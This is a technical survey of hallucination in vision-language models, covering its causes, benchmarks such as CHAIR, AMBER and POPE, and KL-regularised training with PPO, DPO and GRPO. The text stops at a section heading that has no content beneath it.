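# Reducing hallucination in vision-language models with reward design and KL-regularised training

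## Hallucination in vision-language models, and how it is measured

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and diagrams, and describe scenes to people who cannot see them. The models often write things that the image does not support, such as a fork beside a plate that has none or a rider on a parked motorcycle, and researchers call this hallucination. One remedy is to train a model further once it can already describe images, giving faithful responses a higher reward and penalising the model for drifting far from its starting point. Most of the published evidence on this training comes from open models of roughly 3 to 13 billion parameters. These are small compared with commercial systems, so the reported numbers may not hold for larger models.

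### How the models are built

A vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, a connector maps those vectors into the space where the language model represents words, and the language model writes the response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Experiments on hallucination often use LLaVA, an open model family. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that joins an image encoder called CLIP to a language model called Vicuna, with a single linear layer as the connector. CLIP's encoder has about 0.4 billion parameters, and Vicuna has 7 or 13 billion.

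*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du et al., 2023) describes the usual training in three steps. Developers first train the encoder on images and, separately, the language model on text. They then align the two on captioned images until the language model can produce a sensible caption from the encoder's output. Finally, they fine-tune the joined model on instructions about images so that it can answer questions and hold a conversation.

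The last training step uses relatively little data. LLaVA learned from about 150,000 synthetic dialogues, whereas text-only instruction datasets run to more than 100 million examples. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's dialogues from captions and object positions, without access to the images. As Sun and colleagues point out, some of the dialogues therefore contradict their images. Automatic filters do not easily catch these errors, so training on the dialogues partly teaches the model to hallucinate.

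### Why the text departs from the image

Fine-tuning ordinarily maximises likelihood. For an image *v*, a prompt *x* and a reference response *y* of *T* tokens, training raises

$$\log p(y \mid v, x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Xu (2026), in *Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift*, traces hallucination to what this sum leaves out. It contains no term for whether the image supports a token. A token can become probable because the picture shows the thing or because the preceding words usually lead to it, and the objective treats the two cases alike. Where the visual evidence is weak or ambiguous, the preceding words carry more of the load.

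Evidence for this account predates the current models. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tested whether captioning errors came from misreading the image or from relying on common word patterns. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which would have made the same mistakes as the captioning system. One system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a photograph that contained no fork. The image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only model's first guess for the last word was "fork". Across the systems they compared, those that hallucinated more tended to make errors like the text-only model's.

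Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in four vision-language models from 2023. They used COCO, a large collection of photographs annotated with 80 categories of object, which also supplied the images for much of the instruction data. The ten most frequent COCO categories accounted for 42 to 55% of the hallucinated objects in an average image. In images that contained a dining table, the ten categories that most often appear with dining tables accounted for 56 to 66%. These raw counts probably overstate the effect of frequency itself, because a model that often mentions chairs has more chances to be wrong about them, but this explains the dining-table figures less well.

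Errors may also build on one another, since each token depends on those before it. If a model invents a bench, for example, it becomes more likely to invent a person sitting on it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), who introduced the widely used AMBER benchmark, found that hallucinated objects cluster in the middle and later parts of a response, and suggested accumulating error as the reason. An explanation that fits equally well is that descriptions start with the obvious objects and reach the small or doubtful ones later.

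Increasing the image resolution or the size of the language model made little difference in the same tests. When Wang and colleagues raised the resolution from a quarter of its full value to the full value, LLaVA-1.5's overall score rose from 82.9 to 83.5 out of 100. Moving from a 7-billion to a 13-billion-parameter language model slightly reduced the rate of invented objects in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions but slightly increased it in those of MiniGPT-4, another open model.

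### Kinds of error

In an object error, the simplest kind, the response names something that is not in the image. In an attribute error, the response names an object that is in the image but misdescribes one of its properties. Wang and colleagues divide attributes into state (colour or shape, for example), number and action. In a relation error, the response misstates how two objects are related. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests only one relation, whether two objects touch.

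Models from 2023 did worse on attributes and relations than on objects. On yes/no questions scored out of 100, LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.3 on the existence of objects, 64.6 on attributes and 65.6 on relations. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model with vision, scored 94.5, 82.2 and 83.2. The categories are only loosely comparable, because the correct answer is "no" for every existence question but not for every question in the other categories. Still, these scores give no reason to think that objects account for most of the difficulty, and work on hallucination has concentrated on them largely because they are easy to count.

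A question that assumes something false can lead a model to make an error. Sun and colleagues showed models a photograph of a parked motorcycle and asked for the gender of the person riding it. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version trained on better instruction data answered that the rider was a man. In both cases, the nonexistent rider came from the question.

Reasoning errors are the hardest to detect because a model that writes out steps before answering can base a step on something the image does not show and still reach the correct answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, study this in geometry problems, where the text may give enough information for a plausible guess to be correct. When they replaced every training image with a blank one, the trained model's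 accuracy on normal test problems still rose. Final-answer accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether the steps were based on the image.

### Training against hallucination: the vocabulary and a short history

Work on training uses terms from reinforcement learning. The model is called a policy, which is a probability distribution over the responses it might give to an image and a prompt. A reward is a number that scores a response, for instance by how few of its claims the image contradicts. Training makes responses with high rewards more likely. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model, usually the checkpoint from which training began. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, discourages the trained policy from moving too far from the reference policy.

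The penalty is there because a reward only approximates what its designers want. Training can raise the reward without improving what it was meant to measure, which is known as reward hacking. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found a version of this problem in captioning systems trained with reinforcement learning to optimise CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption resembles human captions. The training worsened hallucination in several systems. In one, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2 while the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

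The human-feedback methods date from 2023, when Sun and colleagues paid about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers picked the less hallucinated of two responses. They trained a reward model on these choices and then trained LLaVA against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples fresh responses from the policy during training. Much of the work that followed used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of better and worse responses and needs no separate reward model. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, sort these methods by where the pairs come from. Some researchers insert errors into good responses, others have people or a stronger model correct what the policy wrote, and in one case, RLAIF-V, a stronger model ranks two of the policy's own responses. *MM-RLHF* (2025)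 added a large body of detailed human annotation and argued that leading models seldom went through rigorous alignment of this sort. The online reinforcement learning of 2025 and 2026 returned to fresh samples, mostly through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response against others for the same prompt. According to Zhang and colleagues, visual mathematics dominates this recent work, and the reward usually checks the format of the response and the correctness of its final answer, which is a different target from faithfulness to the image.

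### Counting invented objects: CHAIR and object recall

Claims of progress in this history rest on a handful of measures. The most common for free descriptions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

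To compute the CHAIR scores, a program reduces each word of the caption to its singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms for the 80 COCO categories, so that "player" counts as a person. It handles two-word names separately so that a "hot dog" does not count as a dog. The program then compares the result with the objects that annotators outlined in the image and those that people mentioned in their captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone marks correct mentions as hallucinations. People call a coffee table a "table" although COCO does not label it as a dining table, and their captions leave out objects that the outlines include.

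In 2018, CHAIRs counted sentences, and a caption was typically a single sentence. The measure is now applied to whole descriptions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, asks for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens and counts it as one unit, so one hallucinated object makes the whole description count as a failure. CHAIRs figures from the two periods are therefore not comparable.

CHAIR scores depend heavily on the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption" of the same images, its CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8% and its CHAIRs from 32.7% to 62.7%. LLaVA did slightly better than MultiModal-GPT on CHAIRi with the caption prompt and slightly worse with the description prompt. InstructBLIP, whose captions averaged about eight words, had the best scores with both prompts.

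CHAIR also doesn't measure attributes, relations or objects outside its 80 categories, so calling a red car blue doesn't affect the score. CHAIRi counts every mention of an object, so repeating real objects can lower the hallucination rate. If a description mentions a real dog four times and an absent frisbee once, CHAIRi is 20%, although half of the distinct objects are invented. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, found that 57 to 65% of object mentions in five models' COCO descriptions repeated a category that the same description had already named. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRi was 14.4%, but 26.4% of the distinct objects named were absent from the image, because the model repeated real objects more often than invented ones.

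The largest limitation of both CHAIR scores is that they ignore objects a description leaves out, so an empty description would contain no hallucination. Object recall measures the share of objects in the image that a response names. It can be combined with precision, the share of named objects that are really in the image, using the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two.

An example image has five annotated objects: a person, a dog, a frisbee, a bench and a bicycle. Caption A reads "A person throws a frisbee to a dog beside a car", but the image contains no car. Caption B reads "A person with a dog".

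| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects named | 4 | 2 |
| Objects named but absent | 1 | 0 |
| CHAIRi | 25% | 0% |
| Object recall | 60% | 40% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

For A, precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/5, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / 1.35, or 0.67. For B, precision is 1 and recall is 2/5, which gives 2 × 1 × 0.4 / 1.4, or 0.57. B is the better caption by hallucination rate, but A is better by F1. If A and B were two models, B would rank higher in a paper that reported only CHAIR, even if its encoder had detected only the person and the dog.

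F1 can't establish which caption is better, because it assumes a particular weighting between inventing an object and leaving one out. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research showing that visually impaired users differ on this trade-off, though many put correctness first. A user who does might well choose B. Evaluations should therefore report hallucination and object recall side by side. This is particularly important for trained models, because the four publicly released checkpoints that Lee examined all name fewer objects than the model they started from.

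### AMBER

Wang and colleagues built AMBER with this trade-off in mind. It has 1,004 images, partly from COCO's unlabelled test set and partly from a free photo library, with annotations for 337 kinds of object, about four times as many as COCO. The model receives the prompt "Describe this image.", and a program extracts the nouns from its response and compares them with the annotations, so AMBER does not need a second language model as judge.

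AMBER computes four metrics from the responses. Its CHAIR is the share of named objects that are absent from the image, computed for each response and then averaged, whereas the original CHAIRi pools all mentions. Cover is object recall. Hal, the hallucination rate, is the share of responses that name at least one absent object, and is the counterpart of CHAIRs. Cog is the share of named objects that appear on a list of objects annotators expected a model to hallucinate in that scene.

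| Model (2023) | CHAIR | Object recall | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6% | 67.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| CogVLM | 5.6% | 57.2% | 23.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8% | 51.0% | 36.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6% | 63.0% | 65.3% |

Wang and colleagues' results show how much the choice of metric matters. GPT-4V named the largest share of the objects present and invented the smallest share of those it named, yet more of its responses contained an error than Qwen-VL's or CogVLM's. This is largely because a response that names more objects has more chances to contain an error. If each named object has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a response that names four objects contains an error about 19% of the time, and one that names eight about 34% of the time. The per-response rate is therefore higher for more thorough responses even when accuracy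 per object is the same. When Wang and colleagues cut responses off at different lengths, the hallucination rate and object recall rose together.

AMBER also misses some hallucinations. It tests attributes and relations only through a separate set of yes/no questions, so a description full of wrong colours can still score perfectly. The program discards any noun outside the benchmark's vocabulary, so it doesn't count invented objects of unlisted kinds. Wang and colleagues also report extraction errors, such as treating the colour "orange" as a fruit or the "water" in "water bottle" as an object. They left out images that were too difficult to annotate reliably, which were probably the cluttered scenes where a model would struggle most.

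### POPE and its labels

Because of CHAIR's instability, Li and colleagues replaced free description with yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a car in the image?", in their Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation (POPE). The standard version uses 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways. In the random setting, they can be from any category not annotated in the image. In the popular setting, they are from the most frequent categories missing from the image, and in the adversarial setting, they are from the missing categories that most often appear alongside the objects present. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.7% in the random setting to 81.4% in the popular setting and 74.4% in the adversarial setting, as one would expect if the model reports absent objects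 because they are common or usually accompany those in the image.

POPE's main metric is an F1 score with "yes" as the positive answer. It is best compared with the score of a model that always answers yes, which gets 50% accuracy and an F1 of 66.7. MultiModal-GPT answered yes to almost every question, and LLaVA did so for more than 95% of them. This weakens one of the main arguments for POPE, that its scores are more stable across prompts than CHAIRi's. Across four wordings of the question, LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.78 points, against 3.22 for CHAIRi across four caption prompts. But a model that nearly always answers yes will score close to 66.7 however the question is phrased, and LLaVA averaged 67.4.

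Studies also disagree on whether a model's yes/no answers predict what it writes in a description. Li and colleagues found that none of the 1,303 objects InstructBLIP had said were absent appeared in its captions, and only five of the 1,445 MiniGPT-4 had said were absent appeared in its captions. Sun and colleagues reported that yes/no answers sometimes disagree with a detailed description from the same model. These findings can both be true, because a long description has more room for contradiction than a short caption. POPE is also a poor measure of general usefulness, since MiniGPT-4 beat LLaVA on it but did worse at answering ordinary questions about images.

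More seriously, many of POPE's labels are wrong. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-examine all 500 images. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. A scooter had counted as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a kite over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. Of the "no" labels, only 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous.

The errors mostly label absent objects as present, so they favour models that tend to answer yes. A model that correctly denies the broccoli loses a point that a model agreeing it is there would gain. The original scores therefore partly rewarded hallucination, which is a serious flaw in a benchmark meant to measure it. Correcting the labels changed the ranking of 17 models a good deal. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B, which says yes less often, rose from twelfth to second.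 In the random setting, the number of false positives nearly doubled for most models.

Even with corrected labels, POPE leaves little room for improvement. Many models in the RePOPE tests correctly answered more than 90% of both the yes and the no questions. *DASH* (2025) also concludes that POPE is saturated, based on the label noise among the remaining false positives. *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up models that zoom into images before answering, reports 234 answers that were wrong under the original POPE labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these are right and 41 are dropped as ambiguous, leaving 56 mistakes. A gain of a point or two on the original POPE may therefore reflect only a change in which incorrect labels the model agrees with.

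### MMHal-Bench and the evidence on frontier models

MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, is closer to ordinary use. It has 96 images, each with an open-ended question, covering eight question types and 12 broad groups of COCO objects. It can catch errors that CHAIR and POPE cannot, including false premises like the missing motorcycle rider. However, free-form answers need a judge, which adds cost and makes errors of its own. Sun and colleagues report that the benchmark agrees well with human evaluation.

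Its weakness is that it has only 96 questions. A measured hallucination rate of 50% therefore has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, which is larger than many of the differences between competing methods. Sun and colleagues also chose the questions by adversarial filtering against the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, meaning they looked for questions that this model answered badly. The set is therefore harder for LLaVA than a random sample would be, but not necessarily harder for a model with different weaknesses.

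The firm figures here for large proprietary models are old. GPT-4V's hallucination rate of 30.7% on AMBER dates from 2023, and Yang and colleagues cite 45.9% for the same model on other tasks, so the rate depends on the test as well as the model. In the work from 2026, Lee measured LLaVA-1.5-7B and its descendants, and Zhang and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Xu compared a model built on a 70-billion-parameter language model with several proprietary frontier systems, and judged its responses better grounded on ambiguous spatial questions and false premises. That comparison is qualitative, so it does not measure how often a frontier model of 2026 describes something that is not there, and Xu developed the method that did best in it.

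## The KL-regularised training objective

Most training to reduce hallucination raises the expected reward while keeping the model close to the reference policy. This optimisation problem has an exact solution, so one can calculate what perfect training would achieve and where it would still fail.

### The objective and its optimum

To keep the formulas short, *x* now stands for the image and the prompt together. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

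$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where the KL divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the policy's own responses. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The weight β sets how much reward a nat of divergence costs. Because the average runs over what the policy itself writes, the penalty is lopsided. Dropping a response that the reference policy sometimes gives costs little, whereas regularly giving one that the reference policy almost never gives costs a great deal.

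Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, state the well-known optimum:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by *Z* so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\beta\log Z$, and substitute this into the objective. For each *x*, the terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and leave

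$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

### A reference policy that hallucinates 35% of the time

Suppose the reference policy hallucinates in 35% of its responses to some prompt, and the reward is 1 for a faithful response and 0 otherwise. The optimum multiplies the probability of every faithful response by $e^{1/\beta}$ before renormalising, so its hallucination rate is

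$$\frac{0.35}{0.35+0.65\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

| β | Hallucination rate at the optimum | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 0.08 nats |
| 0.5 | 6.8% | 0.22 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.002% | 0.43 nats |

Removing hallucination entirely requires a KL divergence of −ln 0.65, or 0.43 nats, from the reference policy. At β = 1, a policy that never hallucinated would score 1 − 0.43 = 0.57, less than the 0.65 that the reference policy scores without training. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.043 and the reward rises by 0.35, so the optimal policy almost never hallucinates.

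The formula also determines which faithful responses the trained model gives. Two responses with the same reward keep the relative probability they had under the reference policy, so training filters what that policy already writes. This can have side effects. Suppose the 35% of responses with errors come from a reference policy that writes long descriptions half the time, with errors in 50% of them, and short ones half the time, with errors in 20%. Faithful long descriptions then make up 25% of all responses and faithful short ones 40%. With a very small β, long descriptions fall from 50% of responses to 25/65, or 38%, although the reward does not depend on length.

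### When faithful responses are rare

Setting β = 0.1 removed practically all hallucination in the first example, but it removes very little if the reference policy almost never gives a faithful response. If a faithful response has a probability of one in a million, as might happen with an object that the model consistently misidentifies, the optimum multiplies this probability by about 22,000. That raises it to only 2.2% after renormalising, so about 98% of responses still contain a hallucination.

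In theory, a smaller β would solve the problem. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is about 485 million, and the optimal policy hallucinates in only 0.2% of responses. But a training run that samples eight responses per prompt would produce a faithful one only about once in 125,000 prompts, leaving almost nothing to reinforce. And if the reference probability of a faithful response is exactly zero, no β helps, because the product stays zero. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same difficulty in text-only mathematics by optionally discarding problems that the reference policy fails in every sampled attempt. The later section on theoretical guarantees covers how much training data such methods need when success is possible but rare.

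### PPO: the penalty as part of the reward

In its usual form for language models, PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the penalty also splits into a charge per token:

$$\tilde r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\;+\;\begin{cases}r(x,y)&\text{if }t=T\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

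Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and the reward for the whole response arrives with the last token. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the response. The advantage $A_t$ is the difference between what followed and that estimate. PPO then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

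where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that sampled the current batch. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops earning credit once its probability has risen by 20%.

Some implementations keep this clipped loss and add the KL penalty as a separate term. *ALDEN* (2025) does so for a vision-language model that searches long documents page by page. Each page the model opens adds many visual tokens to the sequence. When these tokens were unconstrained, training fluctuated and the model's outputs quickly lost variety. *ALDEN* therefore uses two KL terms, one for the text the model writes and one that keeps its internal representation of the visual tokens close to the reference model's.

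### DPO: the penalty inside the loss

DPO has neither a reward model nor a visible penalty. It starts from the optimum, which implies that the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt is

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The normaliser *Z*, which would require a sum over every possible response, cancels. DPO also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is the logistic function σ of the reward difference. Putting the policy in place of π* and maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences gives the loss

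$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

A smaller β requires the policy to move further from the reference policy to fit a given preference. To match a judge who prefers the better response 90% of the time, the term inside σ must equal ln 9, or about 2.2. The two log ratios must then differ by 4.4 nats at β = 0.5 and by 11 nats at β = 0.2. Setting β to zero makes the loss constant, so the model learns nothing, whereas in PPO it would remove the penalty.

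DPO has the same optimum as the original objective only under ideal conditions, which include having enough varied preference pairs. The loss measures the policy only on responses in the dataset, which is a problem when the policy would rarely produce those responses, as discussed in a later section.

### GRPO: the penalty as a separate term

GRPO dispenses with the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of *G* responses and calculates the advantage of each from the group's own rewards. *Vision-G1* (2025), which trains the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with its vision encoder frozen, uses the standard form:

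$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in response *i* receives the same advantage. The objective combines PPO's clipped term with an explicit penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

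If five of eight responses are faithful, each faithful one has an advantage of 0.77 and each hallucinated one has an advantage of −1.29. If all eight hallucinate, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty contributes to the gradient. In the one-in-a-million example, nearly every group would have all-zero advantages.

An exact KL divergence would require a sum over all possible responses, so implementations estimate it from the sampled tokens. With $u_t=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, a common estimate for one token is

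$$u_t-\log u_t-1.$$

On average, this estimate equals the true divergence for that token, because $u_t$ averages 1 over tokens drawn from the policy. Unlike the plain log ratio, it is never negative. It is 0.19 for a token whose probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.5, and 0.31 for one whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Tang and colleagues describe a less noisy alternative that sums the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each later position, but they saw little benefit from such refinements in small-scale training.

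Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the effect of β. When 35% of responses hallucinate, a 0/1 reward has a standard deviation of 0.48, so dividing by it roughly doubles the reward's weight relative to the penalty. As hallucination becomes rarer, the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty's relative weight falls further. The closed-form optimum for a fixed β is therefore only an approximate guide to GRPO.

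### What clipping does and what the KL term does

Clipping and the KL penalty both discourage change in the policy, but they measure it from different starting points. Clipping compares the policy with the version that sampled the current batch. The two are identical on the first update, so clipping has an effect only when training reuses a batch for several updates. The starting point also moves with each new batch, so a token's probability could rise by 20% on each of ten batches and end up about six times as high without exceeding a 20% limit. The KL term always compares the policy with the frozen reference policy, so that drift would keep adding to the penalty.

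*Think over Trajectories* (2026) tested different reference policies for the KL penalty on a model that generates videos tracing a route on a map. Without a KL term, the model's output deteriorated quickly during reinforcement learning. Penalising divergence from the old policy, which changes during training, could make the deterioration worse, while penalising divergence from the fixed starting model kept the drawings stable. This result may not carry over to models that write text.

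Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, found that a penalty towards the moving policy can help in other conditions. He trained small transformers to output sequences of seven tokens and rewarded only a perfect answer. GRPO with clipping and a KL penalty had an error rate of 14.5%, which rose to 66.6% when he removed the penalty and kept the clipping. Clipping alone was evidently not enough to stabilise repeated updates on the same batch. However, the experiment provides little evidence about the value of a frozen reference, because the penalty was towards the policy that had sampled the batch.

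Brantley and colleagues instead used no clipping and relied on a single KL term towards the reference policy. With a 7-billion-parameter text-only model trained on competition mathematics, their method reached 76.2% accuracy on the MATH500 test with a KL divergence of 0.078. PPO reached 74.4% with 0.133, and GRPO reached 73.2% with 0.172. The result shows that training can stay close to the reference policy without clipping, but the method also calculates advantages differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clipping.

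### Choosing β

The clearest vision-language evidence on β comes from Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*. They sampled two responses per prompt from the model, labelled the one with the lower CHAIRi as preferred, and trained with DPO at three values of β. Before DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinates in 35% of its AMBER responses, coincidentally the same rate as in the worked example.

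| LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER | Hallucination rate | Object recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.0% | 51.7% |
| β = 0.5 | 18.4% | 48.7% |
| β = 0.3 | 16.2% | 47.4% |
| β = 0.2 | 14.7% | 46.6% |

A weaker penalty reduced hallucination further but also made the model omit more objects, and this trade-off was much worse below β = 0.5. Training at β = 0.5 removed 5.5 points of hallucination for each point of object recall lost, while lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2 removed only 1.8. On the newer LLaVA-MORE-8B, hallucination fell from 38.4% to 17.1%, 14.7% and 14.2% at β = 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and recall was higher at 0.2 (49.7%) than at 0.3 (49.4%). The best β depends on how much a user minds an omitted object compared with an invented one.

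The measured hallucination rates are well above the calculated ones. At β = 0.5, the formula gives 6.8%, but the trained model hallucinated in 18.4% of responses. Training differed from the calculation in several ways. It used a finite set of about 70,000 preference pairs, and the response with the smaller share of invented objects was preferred, even if it still contained one. The closed form describes the result an ideal optimiser would reach for a given reward, so it should not be read as a forecast for a particular run.

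Compagnoni and colleagues partly credit KL regularisation with preserving the model's general abilities during training. Their tests only weakly support this. On AI2D, a test of diagram questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 56.4% to 55.0% at β = 0.5 and 54.7% at β = 0.2, so varying the penalty made almost no difference. They also trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and so limits how much the model changes even without the penalty.

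Values of β don't transfer between methods. Compagnoni and colleagues used 0.2 to 0.5 with DPO, the vision-language GRPO experiments below used 0.01 to 0.1, and Tang and colleagues used 0.001 in their main comparison. Only the ratio of reward to β affects the optimum, so a reward on a scale of 0 to 10 needs a β ten times as large to give the same optimum as that reward on a scale of 0 to 1. Tang and colleagues add that a penalty calculated over whole responses grows with their length, so they suggest making β inversely proportional to the number of tokens.

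### Dropping the penalty

Many developers of text-only reasoning models now omit the KL term. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO and MiMo among the projects that did so and still got strong results. Skywork-OR1 found that the penalty pulled the policy back to the reference model until the policy's mathematics score stopped improving. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and also reported large gains, so the survey's evidence on whether to omit it is mixed even for text-only models.

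Vision-language results also differ on whether the penalty helps. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), changing or removing the penalty in a variant of GRPO moved average accuracy by no more than 0.2%, in runs on 5,000 examples. In *VidBridge-R1* (2025), which trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about videos and describe them, accuracy on questions about long videos fell from 54.7% without a penalty to 47.3% at a weight (β) of 0.05 and 43.9% at 0.10. In *Where to Look* (2026), where a model moves through a scene to find a given viewpoint, the success rate fell from 24.8% before GRPO to 15.0% at β = 0.05 and to 9.4% with a weaker penalty of β = 0.01. Since training harmed the model at both settings, the stronger penalty probably helped by limiting how much the model learned from a poor signal.

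None of these three experiments measured hallucination with CHAIR or AMBER, so the closest evidence is the captioning test in *VidBridge-R1*, which scores precision (how much of a caption is correct) and recall (how much of a human description it covers). Without a KL penalty, precision was 37.9 and recall was 32.8. With a penalty weight of 0.05, precision rose to 40.5 and recall fell to 30.7. In contrast, Compagnoni and colleagues found that a stronger penalty increased both recall and hallucination. A likely explanation is that the two reference policies differ. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B has to reason before it answers, it writes short, precise captions even without training, so keeping the trained model close to it preserves precision. LLaVA-1.5-7B writes longer descriptions with more errors, and the penalty preserves both the length and the errors.

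*VidBridge-R1* used the same number of training samples for every run and attributes the lower scores to the KL penalty slowing learning, so a longer run might have closed the gap. In *Flow-GRPO* (2025), which trained an image generator, a suitable penalty made the generator take longer to reach the same reward. But the penalty also preserved the image quality and variety that the unpenalised version lost, which stopping early would not have done.

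*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) examined a generator of the same kind prompt by prompt. It found that ten prompts lost more than 0.1 in score without the KL term, compared with one when the term was present. The score for "a white sandwich" fell from 0.28 to 0.03 without the term and rose to 0.84 with it.

This kind of damage matters more for hallucination than for mathematics. A checker that compares a final answer with the correct one leaves fairly little room for reward hacking, so letting the policy drift is safer. A reward that counts invented objects misses the same errors as CHAIR, and without a KL penalty nothing in the objective limits those errors. Even so, work on hallucination is also divided over whether to use the penalty. Of two recent reward designs discussed later, SAVOR keeps it, while the printed objective of SARGO has none.

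## Where the reward comes from

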